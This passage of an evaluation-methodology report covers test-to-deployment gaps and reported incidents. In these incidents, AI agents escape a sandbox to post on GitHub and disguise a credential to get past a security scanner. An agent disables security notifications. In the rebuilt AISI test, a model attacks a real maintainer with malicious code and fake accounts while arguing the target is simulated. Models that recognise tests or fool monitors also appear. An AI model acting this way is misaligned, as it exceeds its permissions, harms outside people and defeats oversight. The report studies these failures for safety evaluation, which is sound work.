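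Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. Adversarial training gave classifiers an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But it lowered their general accuracy so much that, for one common design, they scored 8.5 points lower on those frames than classifiers without it. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped more consistently, though at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

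Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, came to a more favourable view of synthetic tests. They collected 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, as well as photographs of shopfronts from Google Street View. They then trained classifiers on artificially distorted images. One method, AugMix, combines simple alterations at random, and another, DeepAugment, passes each image through a second neural network after disturbing that network's internal workings. These are the error rates:

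| Training | ImageNet photographs | Renditions | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Both methods reduced errors on renditions by 5 or 6 points, much more than on ordinary photographs. Neither helped much with French shopfronts, which the classifiers had not seen in training. Hendrycks and his co-authors also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that helped with synthetic corruptions helped with these too.

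The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In an updated version of their paper, Taori and colleagues analysed the renditions and found that AugMix and DeepAugment together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Distorting textures in training plausibly helps with drawings, because their textures differ from those of photographs, and artificial blur is a good imitation of real blur. But none of the distortions imitates the difference between a French shopfront and an American one. These classifiers are long out of date, but the two papers suggest that it is more useful for an evaluator to ask whether a particular constructed change resembles the natural change it stands for than whether synthetic tests carry over in general.

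### A matched comparison for coding agents

In an OpenAI study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six language models respected warnings in a safety test with how often they did so in comparable cases from anonymised logs of real Codex use. Infobae's news article *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures.

All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, they wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. If recognising a test simply made models more careful, they should have done better in the test.

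According to Hsu and Arnesen, the models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of runs, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The overall success rate was 46.1%. A model that mistook a genuine warning for an injected instruction would ignore it and believe it had passed, because ignoring injected instructions is the right response.

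The models made these guesses themselves, so the guess may not account for all of the 38-point difference. An oddly placed or badly worded warning could make a model suspect an attack and also be easier to overlook. OpenAI states only that its experiments suggest the guess helps explain the gap. Part of the gap may also be unrelated to recognition. Hsu and Arnesen say the test cases match the real ones only approximately, and the real warnings may have been clearer or easier to obey.

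Evaluators also cannot assume that tests generally make models look worse. In *SayDo*, the robot benchmark from the previous section, all three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed that they suspected a test. *SayDo* notes that if this pattern holds more widely, simulated tests will underestimate how often such systems act unsafely in use.

### Agreement in level and agreement in rank

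Although the warnings test gave the wrong success rates, OpenAI reports that models with better scores on it also tended to do better in real use. A test agrees with real use in *level* if it gives about the same rate, and in *rank* if it puts models in the same order. It can do either without the other. If two models fail 10 and 12 times per 100,000 sessions, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5, which is typical of the replay forecasts described earlier, is good enough for many plans but may put the models in the wrong order.

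A developer choosing between two versions of a model, or checking whether a change in training made warnings more effective, needs agreement in rank. Deciding whether a failure rate is acceptable, or how many people to hire to review incidents, requires agreement in level. So does setting a pass mark. A rule that a model may be released only if it respects 95% of warnings in the test is hard to justify without knowing how often a model with that score respects warnings in real use.

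The developer could try to correct the test scores by adding the average gap between test and real use, but the gaps in the study varied by 27 points. Suppose model A respects 50% of warnings in the test and model B respects 40%. If A has the smallest gap in the study and B the largest, A respects 60.2% of warnings in real use and B respects 77.4%, so B ranks higher. Gaps in this range could reverse the order of any two models whose test scores are less than 27 points apart. OpenAI found that the order did not usually reverse, but it compared only six models, and with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

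Failure rates in tests also differ from those in real use because evaluators make many tests hard on purpose. When OpenAI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models in August 2025, it said that it had designed the environments to be difficult and that the results did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. It also wanted to move beyond any test that models passed perfectly. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it means that failure rates on the newest tests can stay high even as models improve.

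Selecting difficult cases can also distort comparisons between models. ImageNet-A, one of the image sets Taori and colleagues studied, consists of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker classifiers scored close to chance on it. Among stronger ones, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so much of the set's difficulty was specific to the classifier used to select it. Anthropic's blackmail scenario may distort comparisons in the same way, because the researchers tuned it on Claude models.

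A test that ranks models in the same order as real use can also stop doing so once developers train their models to do well on it. Among classifiers with no special training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. But when researchers trained classifiers to withstand synthetic changes, the gains mostly did not carry over to ImageNetV2. By analogy, the warnings test might rank six models correctly but overrate a seventh whose developer had trained it on similar warnings. The developer would have to repeat the comparison with real use after that training.

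### Failures first seen in use

Evaluators can make a matched comparison only for behaviour they have thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The failures came from a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had made available to some employees under monitoring.

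One failure occurred while the model was attempting a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the challenge's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and published the result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. The challenge was itself an evaluation, but it was designed to measure skill rather than obedience.

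In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. This clearly violated the denial rule, and it happened without an invented deadline or a threat of replacement.

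OpenAI attributes such failures to the model's persistence, which tests for shorter tasks may not reveal. For example, if each attempt to get round a restriction has an independent 1% chance of success, a model that stops after three attempts succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that makes 100 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. A test with a short time limit would make the two models look alike. An evaluator could have found this with a constructed test that varied the time limit, so the episode does not prove that only real use can reveal such failures. However, the evaluator would first have had to realise that the time limit mattered.

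OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. (The next section describes how an incident from July 2026 became a controlled experiment.) It also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own. According to OpenAI, improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but the company gave no figures.

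Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged that all those they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it ran. It was harmless if judged by its outcome, but might not be if judged by what the model attempted. Because the replayed situations came from the period that had prompted the safeguards, the results are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

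In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details. He objected that developers have come to expect misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. If a model has a general tendency to get around whatever blocks its task, tests built from past incidents may teach it to avoid only the methods it has already tried.

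### What monitoring can miss

People found these failures in real use because they were watching for them. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour. Its employees' work is also an unusual sample because it is largely AI research.

Safeguards can hide information as well. If a monitor pauses a session at the first sign of trouble, nobody learns whether the agent would have stopped by itself or caused damage. An agent can also interfere with monitoring. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. Such a failure makes it less likely that anyone will notice what the agent does next.

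Comparisons between models are unreliable when people use the models differently. In an invented example, an old agent fails on 1% of short tasks and 5% of long ones, and users give it long tasks 10% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 1.4%. A new agent fails on 0.8% of short tasks and 4% of long ones, but users trust it more and give it long tasks half of the time. Its overall failure rate is higher, at 2.4%, even though it is safer on both kinds of task. Giving both agents the same set of tasks, as a replay does, avoids this problem, but 2.4% is still the right figure for predicting how often the new agent will fail in use.

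### Harm that depends on the user

Monitors and graders can judge only what is in the record, but the harm from an answer may depend on facts about the user that the record leaves out. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safe for Whom?* using questions about health and personal finance based on Reddit posts. They put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have heavy debt, a chronic illness and little support from other people.

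A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of the same answers twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile. Without a profile, the average rating was about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, it fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both fields. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

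In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could avoid the problem by describing their circumstances when they ask. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without a profile.

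The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not formally validate the judge against human experts. A judge that reads about a person in serious difficulty might lower its rating for almost any answer. Kempermann and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in the exact numbers. The study also does not establish how many users are highly vulnerable, or whether anyone was harmed by following such advice.

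Even so, the result shows a weakness in using real conversations as the standard for judging tests. A log usually contains little beyond what the user wrote. As with the replay forecasts, a grader's results for tests and for real conversations can agree closely and still share the same error. Here, both overestimate safety for vulnerable users. Finding that error requires information from outside the conversation, such as follow-up interviews or records of complaints.

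### Whether tests of a model can establish safety in deployment

The second International AI Safety Report concluded that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, based on logic as well as evidence. It expresses the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it, including prompts, memory and tools, and C is the setting, including the users, the subject and human oversight. B cannot be worked out from M alone unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

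Their example is a medical assistant. One hospital passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. Another uses the same model, but its software requires the model to get the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, and evaluators cannot tell which one is in use by testing the model alone.

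Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it. Even a benchmark built from real data can leave out most of what happens in real use. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million real conversations, some of which supply several turns of history, but it scores only a single response.

To test whether the missing software matters, the researchers ran three models with four sets of instructions each and collected 180 transcripts. Trained coders scored how well the answers helped users to check them, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to encourage this raised the average for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 whatever the instructions. The effect of the instructions therefore depends on the model, and a developer could not assume that a benefit measured on one model would apply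 to another. With only about 15 transcripts per combination, the experiment could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o. It was also a constructed test and did not measure deployed systems.

One objection is that companies already measure their deployed systems through usage data, operational metrics and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a product. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this but reply that measures such as clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals. A user may return every day to an assistant whose answers they cannot check. The researchers think the objection would be better framed as a call to standardise what companies already do, and they support that call. They propose that developers report results for the model, for its interactions with users and for different software around it, and state which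 deployments the evidence covers.

Their reply is less convincing when applied to companies that look for misbehaviour directly. OpenAI's graders count specific failures in real conversations, such as false claims about tools, rather than clicks. But few outsiders can inspect these measurements, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not make any.

The logical argument also doesn't establish how much the software and setting matter for a given property. They affected Claude's score a great deal and apparently didn't affect GPT-4o's at all. The argument shows that safety in deployment can't be deduced from a test of the model alone, but such a test can still be informative, as the warnings test was about the ranking of six models. An evaluator can narrow the gap by testing the model with the product's real software, instructions and permissions. This fixes S in the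 formula, so the evaluator then has to sample or observe only the users and their circumstances.

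## Rebuilding a real incident as a controlled experiment

When an agent harms or tries to harm someone outside a simulation, the log shows what the agent did but not what would have stopped it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to find out what would have stopped the agent in one serious case by rebuilding the situation in a simulator and varying what the model knew.

### What happened in July 2026

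Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI gave the agents live internet access to find their own tools, and switched off the safeguards against misuse to measure their full ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet.

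In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 was therefore 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. After failing to get into the simulated network, Mythos 5 turned to a real, unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick AI coding assistants into helping. A person spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

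The model's written reasoning was inconsistent. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes passages in which the model ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, and later wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine". The model continued anyway, and it also referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

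The answer affects the remedy. Clearer information should have stopped Mythos 5 if it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, but is not enough if the model would have continued anyway.

### Editing what the model knew

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used the summaries that are a standard feature of long agent tasks. An agent that works for many hours produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. A researcher can edit this summary to change what the model has apparently learned while leaving the rest of the situation the same.

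The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made edited versions of it. They let the model resume the task from these versions for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's commands. In separate runs from the same edited summaries, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

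They prepared 16 edits, each adding evidence of the true situation. For example, one added that the agent was on the live public internet, another that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and a third that the attack would affect real people, while a fourth added an explicit statement that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets. They tested each model with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 randomly selected edits, with 25 runs at each level, for 225 runs per model. This design shows how behaviour changes with the amount of evidence, but not which edit matters most.

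In every run, including those with no numbered edits, the researchers also replaced wording such as "personas" with neutral terms. Otherwise, a model that relies on its own notes could repeat an old mistake indefinitely. Any attacks in the experiment therefore happened without that wording, but the comparison can't measure how much the wording contributed to the original incident.

### The gap between statement and action

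With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Its behaviour did not change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which by the rule of three puts its chance of stopping below about 12%. (The researchers counted a run as continuing if the model completed a harmful action, attempted one or prepared for one.)

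The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30%, which is alarming for an explicit prohibition. But the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas the evidence of harm had stopped none. The reason is unclear because the new section differed from the earlier edits in several ways. It contained a command, had a heading partly in capitals, came at the end of the summary, and required the model to reverse what it had already done.

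This is the closest the experiment comes to the denial rule. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would often appear in the developer's or user's instructions rather than in a summary, so the 12% may not apply to an ordinary denial. The edited summary also contradicted itself by still listing the attack as a possible next step, but an agent that discovers a mistake halfway through a real task will often have old plans in its notes too.

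Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. These were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

But the number of models that show a gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the other models. Asking about harm may lead a model that is unsure whether the person exists to give the cautious answer. The evidence that models attack someone they would describe as real is therefore strong for three models rather than six.

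### Why a question can miss the failure

An evaluator who only showed Mythos 5 the summary with 16 edits and asked whether the attack was acceptable would usually have gotten the right answer and passed the model. But when the model resumed the task from the same summary, it failed every time.

One likely reason is that the question draws attention to harm, while during the task the model has to think of it unprompted. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The question tests whether a model can judge an action correctly when asked, but not whether it will stop to make that judgement after hours of work on something else. Models showed a similar gap in PropensityBench's much shorter tasks, where they often used tools they knew were forbidden.

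When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. In the most common one, a model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted in the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. In another, a model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the project must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the project was the intended solution.

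Every invalid argument the researchers found concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and so that the attack could continue. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and could more easily have missed bad arguments for that conclusion.

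Another experiment avoids some of this difficulty. In 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. Yet a judge model that reviewed the new information from the tools found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. An evaluator who asked the model only at the start would miss this change in its answers.

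Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked the necessary details of the training. The pattern would resemble the earlier Anthropic experiment in which safety training removed misbehaviour from chat but not from agentic work.

### A hundred other scenarios

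The researchers generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them to find out whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Each challenge named an in-scope target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. In one, the agent had spent more than 19 hours without gaining access. They recorded how far each model went against an outside party, from investigating it to trying to deliver malicious code.

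| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
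| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models, from two developers, tried to deliver malicious code at least once, so the behavior in the July attack was not limited to one model or scenario. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same propensities might get past them, which could partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

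The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low. The model ran out of context before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and it had created a fake identity in 27% of all runs. The measured rates of zero don't rule out some risk either. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% if all 300 runs are independent, but 3% if the outcome depends entirely on which of the 100 scenarios the model faces.

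These figures are not forecasts for ordinary use, because in every scenario the model had instructions to attack a computer system and started after a long series of failures, with the usual safeguards off. Mythos 5's 60% rate applies to agents already stuck on this kind of task. The scenarios provide no evidence about stuck agents in other kinds of work, such as accounting.

Some models' results differed greatly between the two stages. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the rebuilt incident, but almost never tried to deliver malicious code in the new scenarios. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since preparation counted as continuing in the rebuilt incident. The models may also have continued more often in the rebuilt incident because the attack was already under way. Even the models that stopped typically left the earlier actions against the maintainer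 in place. Researchers could test this explanation with two summaries that differ only in whether the attack has begun.

### When the model suspects a simulation

GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more readily. In the 100 scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. The researchers left Astra out of the main analysis of the rebuilt incident because it was so suspicious. Its attacks still went outside the scope it had been given, which would be a violation even in a simulation.

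The newer Anthropic models show the opposite problem. Mythos 5 considered that the task might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45%. Its successors suspected a test much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the successors are better aligned or better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

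In the rebuilt incident, a model that calls the maintainer simulated is correct. Its arguments may still be invalid, but its attack can't hurt anyone. The original incident provides evidence that no simulation could, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person and attacked them. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, which is reasonable for deciding whether a failure deserves investigation.

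Every repetition of the rebuilt incident also relied on the same summary from a single run. The researchers used Opus 5 both to classify the results and to simulate the environment in the 100 scenarios, even though it was one of the models being tested. They consider their main findings on Mythos 5 sound despite the simulated setting.

### Anthropic's analysis and the review by METR

Anthropic also replayed the transcript and published its own analysis on 23 October 2026, the same day as AISI. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one particular point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two organisations shared findings during their work, so their agreement is not fully independent.

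Anthropic's September analysis of four other cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests is better evidence that the result extends beyond a single incident. In one case, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript much as AISI later did. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

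Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. This supports the view that something about pursuing the task, and not just a lack of knowledge, led Mythos 5 to misread the evidence.

Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models tested in both organisations' simulations, but the results for its successors differ widely. In Anthropic's replication of the September case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, those two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs, and a developer who saw only these figures might think the problem was almost solved. The two teams counted different actions, and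 Anthropic's test included a challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope.

To gauge how often such incidents happen, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result doesn't give a failure rate for stuck agents with internet access, because most of the transcripts presumably didn't involve such agents. The search may also have missed incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out the relevant set of records.

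Motivated reasoning could make detection harder still. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In September, Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but monitors reading the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

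Both organisations have a stake in the explanation, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic trained the model. When the two analyses appeared, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, which evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents, for a future independent review. METR's reviewers will be able to check details that other outsiders cannot, because the published excerpts omit or paraphrase information about the maintainer, including some of what Mythos 5 cited as evidence that the maintainer was not real.

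## Combining the evidence in a decision to release a model

Investigators of the Mythos 5 incident started from a known failure, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to anticipate failures using logs, replays and constructed tests, which measure different things. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) applies two questions from academic journal clubs to safety evaluations: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? When results disagree before a release, the developer also has to decide what to measure next.

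### A working sequence

The sequence below is a proposal. Developers and researchers have described most of the steps separately, and the last column marks what this report adds to connect them.

| Step | For the coding agent | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the safety property and the harm | The agent does not proceed after an explicit denial; the harm is lost or exposed data | Documented practice |
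| 2. Use natural data to find where the property matters | Find denials in logged sessions, and what the agent could reach afterwards | Documented practice |
| 3. Form hypotheses about failure conditions | Violations may need both a deadline and a broken safe route | Documented in research |
| 4. Vary those conditions in stress tests | Run the eight versions of the denial test | Documented in research |
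| 5. Check how often the conditions occur in real use | Count sessions with a denial, a deadline and a broken route | Proposed as a routine step |
| 6. Forecast a rate | Replay recent sessions, and weight the stress-test rates by the counts | Replay documented, weighting proposed |
| 7. Verify after release | Compare the forecast with monitored sessions | Documented practice |

Before combining evidence for a release decision, developers have to define what they want to measure, as in any single stress test. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic's 13 November 2026 guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations*, also advises developers to begin by defining what they want to measure, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting statistical uncertainty.

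Checking the grader is especially important for rare failures. In the invented example used earlier, the coding agent misuses credentials in 40 of every 100,000 sessions. A grader that catches all 40 but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other sessions would report about 140 violations, and about 100 of those would be false alarms.

Anthropic's guidance also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about self-harm scores well on a refusal test but fails to help a person in crisis, so the guidance recommends measuring needless refusals as well. It also recommends testing whole conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, and a coding agent might respect the first denial but work around the third.

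Step five connects the stress test to real use. PropensityBench stops at step four, because it measures how often models misuse tools under pressure but not how often users create that pressure. Counting the conditions can be difficult because a log may not record a deadline unless the user mentions it, and a broken safe route may look like an ordinary software error.

The counts also help the developer choose what to fix. In the invented example, denials with a working safe route cause 10 violations per 100,000 sessions, and denials with a broken one cause 30. If the developer cuts the agent's failure rate with a broken route from 30% to 3%, the forecast drops from 40 to 13 per 100,000, and 10 of those now come from denials with a working route. A developer who looked only at the stress test would keep working on the 3% failure rate and ignore the 1% rate that causes most of the remaining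 violations.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the developer sets both pass marks in advance. The agent passes the natural test if the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is at most 10 per 100,000 sessions, which requires about 30,000 sessions without a violation. It passes the stress test if the bound is at most 1% in each version with a denial, which requires about 300 runs of each version without a violation.

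| Natural test | Stress test | What the developer may conclude | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | Passed | Violations are rare in the sampled use, and none of the tested conditions makes them common in the test | Search for conditions that nobody has tried |
| Passed | Failed | The agent has a failure condition, which is either rare in use or less harmful in real sessions than in the test | Count the condition in more logs, then replay real sessions that contain it |
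| Failed | Passed | Something in real use causes violations, and the stress test left it out or imitated it badly | Check the grader, then replay the failed sessions with one feature removed at a time |
| Failed | Failed | Violations occur in use, and at least one tested condition causes them in the test | Check whether the real failures contain that condition, fix the cause, and run both tests on new cases |

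Passing both tests is weaker evidence if the agent recognised the stress test. The developer can't assume that recognising it made the agent look safer, since OpenAI's matched study of warnings found lower scores in the test than in real use. When searching for new conditions, the developer should therefore vary the signs of testing and oversight as well as the task.

When the agent passes only the natural test, the developer needs to know how often the conditions that cause the failure occur in real use. Suppose the agent violates the rule in 55% of runs that combine a denial, a deadline and a broken route, and a search of 100,000 logged sessions finds no such combination. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 100,000 sessions could still contain it, so a service with a million sessions a day could have up to about 16 violations a day. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way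 in real sessions, which the developer can't check by replaying them because the search found none with all three conditions. The developer could add the missing conditions to real sessions that contain only a denial, or repair the failure without waiting for better data.

If the agent fails only the natural test, the developer should first read the flagged sessions, because in some of them the user may have lifted the denial before the agent went ahead. For the genuine violations, the developer needs to replay the original sessions unchanged as well as versions with a suspected cause, such as a deadline, removed. An agent that violated the rule once in a session might do so in only 20% of replays, so one replay without the deadline and without a violation is very weak evidence that the deadline was the cause.

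An agent that fails both the realistic tasks and the synthetic stress tests may fail them for different reasons. If a deadline appears in only 2 of 12 real violations, making the agent ignore deadlines could prevent at most those two.

### OpenAI's three sources of evidence

OpenAI combines fixed evaluations, observations of training and use, and adversarial audits. It often creates a fixed evaluation after finding a new kind of failure, then tracks the results across later models. One evaluation in the system cards for GPT-6.2, which is close to the denial rule, tests whether agents bypass explicit denials or attack infrastructure outside their task. Others test whether agents hide obstacles from users, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

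During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Monitoring its employees' work then provides evidence from real tasks.

For the audits, OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for failures. The agents change a task or its environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. Some models also invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI uses such failures to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them. When a finding reveals a gap in the fixed evaluations, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a new evaluation.

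A test built this way needs a fresh baseline. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing in each of 1,000 scenarios, and an auditor tries each scenario once. The model will fail in about 50. If the developer makes a fixed test from those 50 scenarios, the same model will fail only two or three of them on the next run, which looks like a large improvement although the model has not changed. To avoid this, the developer can run the old model on the finished test several times before comparing a new model with it. OpenAI's validation may include these repeated runs, but the company does not describe the procedure.

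### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Its authors specify the unacceptable outcomes, then argue that developing or deploying the system will not lead to them. In their early proposal for safety cases about scheming, Balesni and colleagues set out three main arguments: the system is unable to scheme, it is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tries to stop it, or the developer's controls would prevent the outcome. They also gave two supporting arguments, that evaluations would catch scheming before deployment and that training is unlikely to produce it, but considered the science behind these too immature for either to be a main argument.

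The same approach can be adapted to the coding agent, with different evidence for each argument:

- **The agent cannot get round a denial.** This requires capability tests in which the agent has every encouragement to succeed.
- **It could do little damage if it did.** This requires an inventory of what the credentials allow.
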